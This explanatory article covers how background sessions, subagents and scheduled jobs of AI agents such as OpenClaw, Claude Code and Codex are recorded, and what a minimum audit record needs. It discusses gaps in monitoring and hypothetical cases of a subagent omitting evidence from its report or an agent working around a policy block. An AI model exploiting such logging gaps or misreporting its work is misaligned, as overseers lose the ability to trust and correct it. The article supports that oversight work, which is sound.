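# Keeping background AI agent sessions inspectable: separate transcripts, audit logs and what people can see

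## What a background session is and why it is kept apart from the conversation

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that lets it take actions such as reading files, searching a mailbox or sending a message. Agents now do much of their work outside the chat window, in separate runs that have their own records. People need to know these runs exist if they later want to find out what an agent did in their name.

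*Isolated Sessions, Model Quotas, and Auditability* (2026) describes how, on 9 April 2026, a user of OpenClaw discovered that some of their agent's work was recorded outside the main chat. OpenClaw is an agent program that Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs continuously on its owner's computer. According to the United Nations University (UNU), it reads files, browses the web, sends emails and executes commands while the owner sleeps. This user's agent was sending short quotations at regular intervals. Early in the day, the quotations appeared in the main chat transcript. Later ones arrived on the messaging service Telegram but did not appear in the chat log. In OpenClaw's folders, the user found separate session files containing the prompts and exact tool calls behind every successful send.

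The user concluded that the system was "fully auditable", but one person's reading of one installation shows only that records of those messages existed and that a person who thought to look in the right folder could read them. The user did not record what had changed during the day. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the program ran its periodic checks in the main session by default, with separate sessions as an option, so someone had probably switched that option on.

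### Models, harnesses and sessions

The model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a mailbox itself. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, opens it. To get something from outside, the model writes a tool call, a structured request such as a search of the mailbox for a certain invoice number. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

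The harness also handles scheduling. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler runs inside the Gateway, OpenClaw's always-on process, not the model. A job can therefore start at two in the morning with nobody typing, and the model runs only when the harness sends it a prompt.

A session is one continuous run of an agent with its own message history. The model does not retain this history between calls, so the harness sends it again each time, and all of it has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The main conversation is the session in which the user and the agent exchange messages. A background session runs without the user taking part, and its messages do not appear in the main conversation.

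### Scheduled runs, detached jobs and subagents

A scheduled run starts from a clock or an event. Not every scheduled run is a background session, though. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* lists four places where a scheduled job can run:

| Style | Where the job runs | What it knows of earlier conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main | The agent's main session | All of that session's existing context |
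| Isolated | A fresh session for each run | None, beyond a few saved preferences |
| Current | A detached session that posts its final result back to the conversation where the user created the job | A limited stretch from the end of that conversation |
| Custom | A named session that persists between runs | Whatever earlier runs left there |

Other products offer a similar choice. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a recurring instruction to the Hermes agent runs inside the current conversation, while a job on its separate scheduler gets a new, isolated session each time. Defaults also change. By late November 2026, OpenClaw had turned its periodic checks into ordinary scheduled jobs, and according to its *Heartbeat migration*, the check included with a new installation runs in the main conversation. Whether a check leaves its messages in the chat therefore depends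 on a setting the user may never have seen.

Detached jobs are sessions that a person or a program starts and then leaves running. In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, each one is a full conversation that continues with no terminal window attached. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes a screen that lists them all, from which the user can open one, reply and leave again. So a background session need not be a hidden one. Some also leave the user's machine altogether: the saved jobs in Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* run on Anthropic's servers and keep going when the laptop is shut. (OpenClaw has used "detached" more broadly, for subagents and isolated scheduled jobs as well.)

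A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task in a separate session. It usually begins without the parent's conversation. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, the parent passes a new subagent only the text of the request, so that text has to include any file path or earlier decision the subagent needs. The exception is a fork, which starts with a copy of the conversation so far. Either way, only the subagent's final message goes back to the parent, which may shorten it further before the user reads it.

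Background sessions mostly run without a person to consult. OpenClaw explicitly tells its isolated runs that nobody is present to clarify or approve, and it requires the final reply to be the finished work rather than a plan or a question. Anthropic removes the tool for asking the user a question from every subagent except a fork. An agent with a doubt it would have raised in the chat therefore tends to guess, or to mention the doubt in a report that another agent condenses.

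### Why designers separate them

The plainest reason is cost. A periodic check inside the main conversation carries that conversation's whole history with it, even if the check amounts to "anything new in the inbox?" On 14 March 2026 the developer George Zhang added an option to OpenClaw that gives each check a fresh session. Zhang's description of the change, pull request 46634, appears in a copy of the code repository under OpenClaw's *Generated Docs Artifacts* (2026). It puts the saving at from about 100,000 tokens per check down to between 2,000 and 5,000. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

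At one check every half hour, OpenClaw's usual interval, that would cut daily use from 4.8 million tokens to between 96,000 and 240,000. The per-check figure is a round estimate from the person who wrote the feature, whose description includes no measurements. OpenClaw's user documentation later repeated it in its advice on cost, without adding evidence. The saving must also depend heavily on the length of the main conversation, so a user who started chatting yesterday would save far less. Model providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill may not fall as steeply as the token count. Still, the feature almost certainly reduces token use.

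Irrelevant text costs money to process and also makes a model perform worse. Anthropic describes a model's context as a finite attention budget, because as the text grows longer, models find particular facts less precisely and reason less well across distant passages. A subagent that opens dozens of files to answer one question keeps those files in its own session and returns a summary. The OpenClaw user gave a similar explanation for the missing quotations, saying that isolation keeps off-topic prompts out of the main conversation.

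Separate sessions can also run at the same time. If three subagents review the same code for style, security and failing tests, the review takes only as long as the slowest of them. Each subagent can also use a model suited to its job, which is harder in a shared session. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a check that switches the main session to a small, cheap model can leave that model in place, and the user's next message may then overflow the model's smaller context window.

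The reason most directly related to safety is that a separate session can have narrower permissions. A subagent that only reviews documents can have tools for reading and searching but none for editing, so it cannot change a file by accident. But running an agent in a separate session does not automatically narrow its permissions. According to Anthropic's guide, a subagent inherits every tool available to subagents unless its definition includes a list of tools. In OpenClaw, an agent cannot give a scheduled job more tools than the agent had when it created the job, but a job that the operator creates without a tool list is unrestricted. Access to credentials can be even less restricted. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes a design in which subagents can always fall back on the main agent's logins, and adds that full isolation of credentials was not yet possible.

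Separation can also harm the work itself. Two days after the first discovery, the same OpenClaw user wrote in *Heartbeat & Contextual Synthesis* (2026) that the isolated session had been "improvising in a vacuum". It had the standing files describing the user and the agent, but the user had to make it look up their recent thinking before acting. Isolation also didn't fully protect the main chat, because the checks drew on the same usage quota. When they exhausted it, OpenClaw silently switched to a different company's model, and the user noticed only because the quotations began to carry that model's name as a signature.

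Background sessions are kept apart to make the work cheaper and more accurate, not to hide anything from the user. The missing messages were a side effect of that design. This makes the problem easier to fix than deliberate concealment would be, but the designers may not have thought to explain an effect they hadn't planned.

### Five things a person might see

People who ask to see "the log" of an agent's work can mean different things. The chat is what the application displays to the user, and it can leave out parts of even the main conversation. For example, OpenClaw's web chat hides the prompts that trigger periodic checks and the replies that report nothing new, although the stored session can still contain both.

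A transcript is the stored sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results from one session, and each background session has its own. The OpenClaw user found transcripts. A transcript is usually the fullest of the five accounts of what the agent read and wrote.

A trace is a set of timed, nested records of an agent's operations. The harness exports it to a monitoring system, often in a common format called OpenTelemetry, and engineers use it to find slow or failing steps. The events that Anthropic exports from Cowork, its agent for office work, cover tool calls, files the agent read or changed, and whether a person or an automatic rule approved each action, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for companies adopting Claude, explains that in current versions the export leaves out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless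 an administrator turns them on. Without them, a reader might learn from the trace that the agent sent an email at 02:04 but not what the email said.

An audit log is a record of actions kept so that someone can later establish what was done, by whom and on whose authority. Here too, some products provide less than the name suggests. Anthropic's audit logs, for example, record who did what and when, but not prompts or replies. The OpenClaw user's files were nearly the reverse, rich in content. The user called them a "total audit trail", but this confuses a transcript with an audit log, since a transcript can show that an agent sent a message without showing who authorised the job that sent it.

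A model's written reasoning is the text it produces while working toward an answer, where the product makes that text available. In July 2026, OpenClaw could deliver it as a separate message marked "Thinking", so the owner could see why the agent had contacted them. The setting was off by default, and the documentation warned that it could leak more internal detail than the owner wanted. Written reasoning is still model output, and it can omit things that affected the result.

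None of the five shows the computation inside the model that produced the text.

### Who can read the record

One person may be able to inspect a session that another can't, so calling a session "inspectable" means little without saying who can inspect it. The four parties that matter here are the user whose agent did the work, the operator or employer who runs the system, the vendor who makes the software, and an outside auditor.

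What people could see of a Cowork session changed within a year. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that Cowork stored conversation history on users' own computers and that its activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a company's compliance staff use to retrieve what employees and Claude have written. Employers could turn on a trace of tool activity and costs, but Anthropic said this did not replace audit logging. They had no central way to retrieve the rest, so an outside auditor would have had to start with employees' computers. Anthropic advised companies that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

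Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that Enterprise customers could retrieve those sessions, with prompts, responses and tool activity in one record. The first release only partly closed the gap the announcement described, because it left out Claude Code sessions that reached the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. As a result, what an employer could read could differ between two employees doing the same task.

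Where a session runs affects whether the vendor holds a record of it. Anthropic now saves Cowork sessions that run on its servers to the member's Claude account, whereas the history of a local session is stored on the user's computer. A trace containing an employee's email address and folder names may also go to the employer's security team, in a monitoring system the employee never sees. If a vendor encrypts the instructions that pass between agents, users cannot read them even when the file is on their own disk.

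A readable record may still go unread, and Anthropic's lesson for companies is that a record no one reviews isn't a control.

### An invoice run at 02:00

In this invented example, a small firm has an agent that checks for unpaid invoices every night at 02:00. One night it starts two subagents. One reads the firm's mailbox for customer messages about payment, and the other reads the bank export, a file listing recent transactions on the firm's account. The scheduled agent compares their reports with the list of open invoices and sends three reminder emails, including one to a customer who has already paid. It leaves one line in the chat: "Three reminders sent".

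The line in the chat is true. The owner learns of the trouble when the customer complains, and wants to know where the mistake was made. There are several candidates:

- The bank export ended on the previous afternoon and the payment arrived that evening, in which case both subagents may have done exactly what the scheduled agent asked.
- The payment was in the export under the name of the customer's parent company, and the subagent reading the file did not connect the two.
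- The other subagent found an email saying "paid this morning" and left it out of its final message.
- The scheduled agent asked for the wrong thing, for instance only for payments that quoted an invoice number.
- Both reports were correct and complete, and the scheduled agent overlooked a line in one of them.

Each problem needs a different fix. A stale export needs a later download, and a badly worded request needs rewriting, but neither change would help if the scheduled agent misread a good report. The owner cannot tell from the chat which problem occurred. The evidence that could show this is spread over three sessions, one for the scheduled agent and one for each of the two subagents, and the owner took part in none of them.

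## Finding out what ran: the records a background session leaves

The owner of the invoice firm has to find three sessions before reading any of them, and needs to know what started each one, what task it had and whether it finished. It is safer to list everything in the harness's storage and work back from each session to whatever started it. Following only the calls in the main conversation misses any agent that a subagent started, because that call is in the subagent's session.

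OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) all let people find out what ran in the background, but they differ in where they record what started a session.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw changed how it handles periodic checks several times during 2026, and someone following instructions for the wrong version can miss runs. In late April, it kept task records for detached work such as subagents and isolated scheduled jobs, but not for periodic checks, which it then called heartbeats. So a list of tasks probably would not have helped the user who went looking for the missing quotations that month.

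The chat could also leave out more than routine acknowledgements. An agent with nothing to report at a heartbeat was supposed to reply `HEARTBEAT_OK`. When this code came at the start or end of a reply, OpenClaw removed it and dropped the rest if 300 characters or fewer remained. If an agent had written "One customer may have paid twice" next to the code, the owner would not have received that sentence, although the transcript could still contain it.

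In version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw moved heartbeat schedules into its general scheduler, now called Automations, according to the release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*. The schedule then appeared in the list of jobs, but individual checks still had no task record. According to OpenClaw's *Background tasks*, as it stood on 28 September, these kinds of work did have one:

- subagents
- outside coding agents that OpenClaw runs
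- agent commands from the command line
- image, music and video generation
- every run of a scheduled job, including jobs in the main session

Ordinary chat turns and heartbeats did not create task records. A task record could identify both the session where the work ran (`childSessionKey`) and the session that the request came from (`requesterSessionKey`).

By 12 October, OpenClaw was labelling automatic turns in the transcript, so a reader could tell a scheduled check from a wake-up that followed a finished command. Silent checks stayed hidden in the chat, but OpenClaw kept the latest meaningful result as context for the user's next turn, so the agent's answer could draw on something the user had never seen.

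As of 24 November, periodic checks in OpenClaw are ordinary scheduled jobs. A check gets the same kind of run history as any other job, even if it runs in the main conversation, and the repair command that converts old heartbeats (`openclaw doctor --fix`) keeps their history. A check with nothing to report returns `NO_REPLY`, which posts nothing to the chat, and the agent can record a meaningful outcome without sending a message. The separate task ledger seems to be gone, since OpenClaw's current overview, *Automation*, no longer mentions it and now uses the ledger's old web address.

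On a current installation, a user can find a run in five steps. The commands come from OpenClaw's *Automations* (as of 22 November) and *Manage automations* (as of 24 October).

1. Run `openclaw automations list --all`. Without `--all`, the list leaves out disabled jobs. The older command name, `openclaw cron`, still works.
2. Run `openclaw automations get` with the job's ID to see its stored definition, including the schedule and the instructions.
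3. Run `openclaw automations runs` with the same ID to see when the job ran. Adding `--run-id` selects one exact run.
4. In the Control UI, OpenClaw's web interface, choose "View transcript" on that run.
5. Open "Subagents" from the parent conversation to see the agents it started.

The result of the fourth step depends on where the job ran and how long ago. An isolated run has its own transcript, but in a custom or main session the reader has to find the right night's run among other messages. If the record of a run is missing or ambiguous, OpenClaw shows no transcript, which is better than opening the wrong one. By default, OpenClaw removes an isolated run's session entry after 24 hours but keeps the run history for seven days.

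The run history has separate fields for whether the work ran and whether the whole request completed. A job can run without error and still fail because OpenClaw could not deliver its result. If OpenClaw suppressed the message because the agent chose to stay silent, the history records that reason. An owner who received nothing can therefore tell a job that never ran from one that ran and had nothing to report. But both fields could show success for the invoice run, because neither depends on whether the right customers got the emails.

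Subagents need the fifth step because their session names don't show which conversation started them. According to OpenClaw, each name contains the agent's ID, the word "subagent" and a random identifier. In July, the chat command `/subagents info` also gave the path of the transcript file, according to OpenClaw. The path was useful because the program's built-in tool for reading session history gave only a limited, filtered view. In May, OpenClaw had directed anyone who needed the full text to the transcript file.

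### Claude Code

Claude Code stores its sessions as files under `~/.claude/projects/`, grouped by the user's working folder. Each session that used subagents has a folder named after its session ID, which contains a folder called `subagents`. According to Anthropic, a subagent's transcript is named `agent-<subagent ID>.jsonl`, where JSONL is a text format with one record per line. A small companion file has the same name but ends in `.meta.json`.

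Anthropic's guide mentions the companion file only as a place to look up a subagent's name. A fuller description comes from *Can we see what an agent's sub-agents are doing?* (August 2026), a study of the records on one machine. Its author found five useful fields:

| Field | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| `agentType` | The kind of subagent, such as "general-purpose" |
| `description` | The task in one line |
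| `toolUseId` | The ID of the tool call that started the subagent |
| `parentAgentId` | The ID of the subagent that started this one, or nothing if the main conversation did |
| `spawnDepth` | How many layers below the main conversation the subagent ran |

A session's companion files list its subagents, one file for each. Counting every file doubles the total, because each subagent has two. The study's author made this mistake in an earlier count, reporting 76, 44 and 20 subagents in three sessions that had 38, 22 and 10.

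The next step is to search the parent's transcript for the `toolUseId`, which finds the call that started the subagent and any result that came back. Searching the parent for the subagent's own ID found nothing on this machine, so someone who tried only that could wrongly conclude that the two sessions were unconnected. The subagent's first message contains its full instructions, if the product stores them in readable form. For the invoice run, the folder would hold two companion files, perhaps with the descriptions "Find emails about payment" and "Match bank export to invoices", each with a depth of 1 and no parent subagent.

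Searching by ID is safer than searching by name, because a newer subagent can take a name that the main agent gave to an earlier one. A subagent keeps its ID even when Claude resumes it after it has finished, so a single transcript can contain two pieces of work from different times. Someone checking the 02:00 run therefore has to look at the timestamps inside the file.

Developers can also list sessions and subagents through Anthropic's software kit. After compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary, the kit's usual function for fetching a session's messages returns only what the agent would see on resuming. In Anthropic's example, the function returns 18 messages for a session with 503 stored entries. Someone checking what happened needs the raw entries, which a different function loads. Compacting the main conversation doesn't affect subagent transcripts,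 because they are in separate files.

The folder also keeps more than the screen shows, because the panel removes a successful subagent's row as soon as the subagent finishes. But Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default.

### Codex

Codex calls a session a thread and stores each one in a "rollout" file. Subagents' rollouts go in the same set of folders as those of every other session, so a file's location doesn't show whether it came from a subagent, but its header does. In the one example that *Can we see what an agent's sub-agents are doing?* describes, `thread_source` is "subagent" and `parent_thread_id` identifies the session that started it. That header also contains the depth, a nickname ("Carver") and a path.

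To list Codex subagents, a person would read each rollout's header, keep the rollouts labeled as subagents and group them by parent ID. Unlike Claude Code, Codex doesn't store a one-line description in a companion file, so the task appears only in the subagent's first message.

The path shows where a subagent belongs in the tree. According to *Codex Source Dive (III)*, an independent reading of the program's source code, the first agent is `/root`, and a subagent it starts for a schema audit might be `/root/schema_audit`. If that subagent started another agent, the new agent's path would be one part longer. The nickname is less useful as evidence, because OpenAI's *Subagents* describes nicknames as display-only labels.

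Codex also stores more about the exchanges between parent and subagent. On the machine in the study, the parent's rollout contained the calls that started the subagent, sent it messages, gave it further tasks and waited for it. Separate timed `sub_agent_activity` events recorded when the subagent started and when the parent interacted with it. The study found no event marking the subagent's end and warns developers not to build a display that waits for one.

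An end event might not mean that a subagent has finished for good. According to *Codex Source Dive (III)*, a subagent in Codex is a persistent thread, and a follow-up task can wake it after it has gone idle. Codex saves the links between parent and child threads and rebuilds the tree when someone resumes the session, so the agent's `list_agents` tool can still find earlier subagents.

In June 2026, Codex allowed only one layer of subagents unless the user changed a setting, according to OpenAI. The parent's rollout should therefore show every subagent by default, because no subagent could start another. The user could switch between active threads with the `/agent` command. OpenAI also described an experimental batch feature that records outcomes much more clearly. It starts one worker for each row of a spreadsheet and exports a table with each row's status, last error and result. If a worker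 stops without reporting, Codex marks its row with an error.

### What one machine's records contained

The August study is valuable because it checked these links against real files. The machine had three Claude Code sessions that had used subagents. There were 70 subagents in all, with 8,827 records between them. One session was still running during the study.

| Session | Subagents | Size of their transcripts | Size of the main transcript | Subagents started by other subagents |
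| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| release-video | 22 | 200 MB | 101 MB | 0 |
| the-gatherer | 38 | 11 MB | 292 MB | 0 |
| rl-llm-wiki | 10 | 3.8 MB | 10 MB | 7 |

In the release-video session, the subagents wrote about twice as much as the main agent. The source's whole argument for showing users what subagents do is based on this session. It does show that someone who opens only the main transcript can miss most of the recorded material, but this happened in only one of the three sessions. Across all three, the subagents' files totaled about 215 MB and the main transcripts about 403 MB. Size is also a poor measure of activity, since one long tool result can take up more space than hundreds of short commands.

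The links were more consistent. All 70 subagents had a companion file containing an ID for the call that started it. When 32 of these IDs were looked up in the session transcripts, 30 led to a real tool call with a matching result. The two that failed belonged to subagents in the rl-llm-wiki session that other subagents had started.

The author suggests planning for about 95 percent of links to resolve, but the rate probably differs between direct and nested subagents. The 32 subagents seem to have been the 22 from release-video and the 10 from rl-llm-wiki. If so, the links resolved for all 25 direct subagents but only 5 of the 7 nested ones. Seven is too few for a reliable rate. Still, someone who can't find a nested subagent's starting call in the main transcript should look in the transcript of the subagent named as its parent, because the parent made the call.

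In the rl-llm-wiki session, the main agent started three subagents, and those three started seven more. Someone who read only the main transcript would count three subagents when ten had run. The error would probably be larger in sessions with deeper nesting. Claude Code now allows up to three layers by default, with no limit on the total number of subagents in a session.

Background work also shows up in token counts. The 70 subagents produced 2.34 million output tokens and read 554 million cached tokens, which cost less. The release-video session accounted for 499 million of those cached tokens. An owner who sees unexpectedly high usage after a night with little chat activity has a reason to check the session files.

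The study covers only three sessions on one machine, and the person who ran it wanted to build a display for this information. The Codex findings rest on a single subagent among 44 rollouts. Anthropic's documentation supports the location of the Claude Code files, but the meaning of most fields in the companion file comes from the study alone, so an update could change them without notice. The evidence is enough to show where to look, but not how often the links fail on other people's machines.

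### Telling finished, working and abandoned runs apart

Finding out which sessions have finished is harder than listing them. The owner can't reliably tell from file times alone, because a stopped agent no longer writes to its transcript, but a working agent can also pause its writing while it waits for a slow command or a long reply from the model.

The August study measured 8,757 gaps between consecutive records in the subagents' transcripts. Half were under 2.7 seconds and 99 percent were under 112 seconds, but 257 lasted more than a minute and 10 lasted more than five minutes. The longest silence from a subagent that was still working was 601 seconds. A rule that treated a subagent as dead after one minute of silence would therefore have been wrong 257 times on this machine. Waiting eleven minutes would have avoided these errors, but only because no working subagent there happened to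 stay silent for longer.

Total running time doesn't show whether a task has stopped, either. In September, OpenClaw's health check flagged any task that had been running for more than 30 minutes as an error, while one of the subagents in the study had been running for 117 minutes. Such a flag is only a reason to look at the task.

The last message in a transcript doesn't show whether the subagent finished, either. All 70 transcripts ended with text from the subagent, including those where it hadn't finished. A subagent whose last message is "I'll check the remaining files" may be about to check them, or someone may have shut the program down just after it wrote that.

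The better evidence is in the parent's transcript. A completed subagent's final message appears there as the result of the call that started it. The study's author combined this with a check on whether the parent's program was still running:

- **Finished:** the parent has received a result for the starting call.
- **Working:** there is no result, and the program running the parent is still alive.
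- **Abandoned:** there is no result, and that program has stopped.

The third category is necessary because a subagent whose program dies will never return a result. Without that category, a display would forever count the subagent as working, and the owner might keep waiting for its report.

The rule needs an adjustment for current versions of Claude Code. The study covered version 2.1.209, but current versions start most subagents in the background and deliver their reports in a later notification. The call that starts a subagent may get an immediate reply confirming only that the subagent has begun, so the original rule would count the subagent as finished. A safer test is whether the subagent's final report has reached the parent, either as a tool result or in a notification. If Claude has resumed the subagent, the report must come after the message that resumed it.

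Which program the owner checks also matters. OpenClaw's runs belong to the Gateway, so closing the window that displays them doesn't stop them. OpenClaw warns that an empty client process is no evidence that a run has ended. Its September task ledger separated a task's stored status from what the program could currently observe. A task could have the status "running" while its execution was "unknown", which meant only that OpenClaw couldn't observe it. If the information needed to confirm a task was missing for more than five minutes, or 30 minutes for some subagents, OpenClaw marked the task as "lost".

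Nobody has yet shown that the rule works for Codex, because the study found no event marking the end of a subagent's work. A reader can look for a final report in the parent's rollout, but Codex allows later follow-up tasks, so "idle" may be a more accurate label than "finished".

None of these labels shows what the agent did outside the harness. An abandoned run may already have sent emails, and according to OpenClaw, recovering an interrupted run cannot undo effects already under way. If the invoice agent had crashed after sending its second reminder, the history would show a failure even though two customers had received an email. The owner would have to check the firm's sent mail before running the job again.

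A finished run can be just as misleading. A subagent that fails also sends its parent a message, containing the error and whatever it last wrote, so the owner has to read the message before treating the task as a success. In the invoice example, suppose both subagents returned complete reports and the scheduled agent ended normally. That would rule out a crash but none of the five possible explanations for the mistaken reminder, because each describes a run that finished with a wrong answer. To choose between them, the owner needs to see what the bank export contained and what each agent wrote about it.

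## Choosing what to record

The owner can read only what someone arranged to keep before the run began. If the harness stored the name and time of each tool call but not its input and output, the record won't show what the bank export contained. The easiest way to decide what to record is to start from the questions a later reader will ask.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out five such questions. They argue that nobody can hold an agent system to account unless the system keeps evidence that supports a verdict.

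| Question | Name in the paper | What the record needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened? | Action recoverability | The actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct each one |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | The phases around each action, such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents |
| Did it comply with the rules? | Policy checkability | Every fact that a rule depends on |
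| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the component that acted back to the person who asked |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Evidence integrity | Protection against silent changes |

A record can do well on some of these and fail on another. In the paper's main example, an agent looks up customer records and then sends an email. A log with both actions looks complete but may omit that a policy check blocked the first draft, that the agent reworded it and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, a reader can't tell a run in which nothing was blocked from one where the agent worked around a block.

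When agents delegate, it is easy to lose track of who is responsible. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B runs an add-on that calls an outside service, a log of B's call shows that B acted but not that A assigned the task. Most background work is delegated in this way. Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call before it runs, logs the immediate executor and the session, but little of the chain of delegation above them.

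### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues attach measures to each question. "What happened?" has two:

- Action coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions
- Record fidelity = the average, over the recorded actions only, of (required fields recorded ÷ required fields)

The relevant actions depend on the system, but they typically include tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations. Coverage and fidelity are both necessary measures because a log can list every tool call by name but omit all the arguments and results. Its coverage would then be 1 and its fidelity close to 0.

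Suppose the invoice run took 20 relevant actions: two delegations, three emails, and 15 searches and file reads. The log is missing two mailbox searches that timed out before the subagent tried again, so coverage is 18/20, or 0.90.

Suppose also that each record needs five fields: the time, the agent, the kind of action, the input and the result. Sixteen records have all five, but the two delegation records have only four, because the harness logged that the scheduled agent started a subagent but not what the agent wrote to it. Mean fidelity is (16 × 1 + 2 × 0.8)/18, or about 0.98.

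Both scores look good, but the log doesn't show whether the scheduled agent told the bank subagent to check for payments. The owner therefore still can't tell whether a badly worded request, one of the five possible explanations, caused the mistaken reminder. The missing instructions count no more toward the average than the timestamp on a file read.

A firm cannot calculate coverage from its log alone. We know the total of 20 here only because the example is invented. A real firm would need a second source, such as the mail server's list of sent messages, to find actions that its log had missed. For events entirely inside the harness, such as a search that timed out, there may be no second source.

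The paper defines a run as auditable when every measure that matters clears a threshold the operator has chosen, but it gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds. The invoice run would pass if the thresholds for coverage and fidelity were both 0.90. A firm would learn more from scoring each kind of action separately. Delegations would score 0.8 and every other kind of action 1.0, which would probably lead someone to ask what was missing from the delegation records.

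The measures for context follow the same pattern, with one for the share of phases the record covers and another for how much of the run falls in the gaps. A record that covers 90 percent of phases might be missing one step or a thousand. Neither measure distinguishes a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and the paper leaves this as an open problem. If the invoice log contains no approvals, perhaps nobody approved the emails, or perhaps the harness doesn't log approvals. Writing "no approval required" instead of leaving a blank would resolve the ambiguity in this case.

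### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Checking a rule against a record has three possible results: the run complied, the run broke the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues consider only rules that a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool needs the user's prior approval". Their analysis doesn't cover rules that need judgement, such as "don't disclose anything that could identify the customer".

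Their formal result is that a rule is undecidable if a field it depends on is absent from every record that could bear on the rule, however many events the log contains. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and they say themselves that the result isn't deep. It matters because a log format applies to every event of a given kind. If a developer leaves a field out of the format, it will be missing from all of those records, and no rule that uses it can be decided.

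The invoice firm might have a rule that the scheduled agent must ask a subagent to look for a customer's payment before sending that customer a reminder. Only the two delegation records could contain this request, and neither includes the text of the instructions. Without that text, the firm also can't check whether instructions give the date of the bank export or leave out account numbers, if it has rules requiring either. Adding a field for the text to each delegation record could make all three rules checkable, which logging another 500 file reads would not do.

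The paper measures this by the share of an operator's rules that can be checked from the record. If the firm had ten rules and only these three could not be checked, its record would score 0.7, compared with 0.98 for fidelity. This is probably the paper's most useful measure, because it is based on what people want to know.

The result applies to all the surviving evidence together, not to one log file. A Claude Code subagent's transcript normally opens with its instructions, so an owner who still has that file can find instructions missing from the log. The result is also slightly stricter than checking is in practice, because it assumes that a reader needs every field a rule mentions. Sometimes fewer fields are enough to prove a breach. If a rule allows two reminders a night and requires approval for each, three reminders sent in one night break it whatever the approval field contains.

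### A minimum record for a background run

Answering the questions requires recording nine things. Every entry also needs a time and a session ID so that people can put the entries in order.

| Field | What it lets a reader decide |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger: the schedule, event or message that started the run | Whether the run should have happened at all, and at that time |
| Authority: who set up the job, and the permissions it ran with | Whether anyone entitled to do so had allowed the agent to email customers |
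| Parent: the session that started this one | Which agent asked for the work, and which transcript to open next |
| Model actually used | Whether a switch to another model might explain a change in the work |
| Delegation message, in full | Whether a subagent departed from its instructions or received the wrong ones |
| Tool arguments and results | What the agent looked for, what came back and what it sent |
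| Retries, including failed attempts | Whether an action happened twice, or succeeded only after a block |
| Approvals: who or what decided, and about which action | Whether a person agreed to this email, or only to emails in general |
| Outcome: the final report and any effects outside the harness | Whether the run did what its report describes |

Yu (2026) arrives at a similar list from software engineering in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*. Yu's "action audit trail" is a reusable design that logs tool calls with their parameters, links each action to the request that triggered it and records errors. Fields are easy to omit, as in the paper's sample code, which stores the time, session, function name and phase of a call but not its parameters.

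Yu also wants the record to include the agent's chain of reasoning. The reasoning can be a useful hint where a product provides it, but a minimum record does not need it because none of the decisions in the table depends on it.

Authority is probably the field that developers most often get wrong without noticing. According to Anthropic, the events Claude Code exports identify the credential it used to call Anthropic's service. If one application serves many people, that credential belongs to the application, so the developer has to attach each end user's identity separately. Otherwise, a log of the invoice runs could show the same service account every night, regardless of who created the job.

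The model field should record the model that answered, which may differ from the one in the settings. One OpenClaw user's agent switched to another company's model after using up a quota, and a log of the configured model would not have shown the switch.

### Why ordinary security logs are not enough

On 8 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described how it runs Codex internally and argued that the security logs companies already collect from their computers mostly show what happened. They record that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a network connection. The security team still has to work out why Codex did it, or what the user wanted.

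Codex can export records that include the user's prompts, decisions on whether to approve a tool call, tool results, and whether a network filter allowed or denied a connection. At OpenAI, when security software on an employee's computer flags something odd, a separate AI agent reads these records and passes its analysis to the security team. The team then tries to distinguish expected behavior and harmless mistakes from activity that needs escalation.

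OpenAI's argument is convincing, although the company sells Codex and its statement gives no figures for how often the extra records settled a case. The mail server's log for the invoice run would list three messages sent shortly after two in the morning, but it wouldn't show which one was a mistake. Prompts and approvals are evidence about intent, though a reader still has to infer why the model chose a particular action.

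The same statement shows why an approval record has to name the approver. OpenAI uses a feature that sends some requests to an approval subagent, which can allow low-risk actions without interrupting the user. It can also allow high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation. If the log records only "approved", a reader can't tell whether the subagent or a person made the decision.

### How traces represent agents

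OpenTelemetry, the open project behind the common trace format, builds its traces from spans. A span records one operation's start, duration and details. Spans nest, so a reader can see which operation caused which.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the span for one agent run `invoke_agent`. OpenTelemetry's 2026 walkthrough *Inside the LLM Call* shows such a span containing a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses the same structure on its agent platform. According to Cloudflare, subagent work appears under the operation that started it, and approvals get their own span, `tool_approval`.

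On such a platform, part of the invoice run might look like this:

```
invoke_agent  invoice-check
  chat
  execute_tool  start_subagent
    invoke_agent  mailbox-reader
      chat
      execute_tool  search_mail
  execute_tool  start_subagent
    invoke_agent  bank-reader
      chat
      execute_tool  read_file
  chat
  execute_tool  send_email   (three times)
```

This structure covers some of the minimum record well. The nesting shows the parent of each piece of work. The agent span has separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that responded, so a silent switch would be visible. It can also contain the agent and conversation IDs, token counts and the type of any error.

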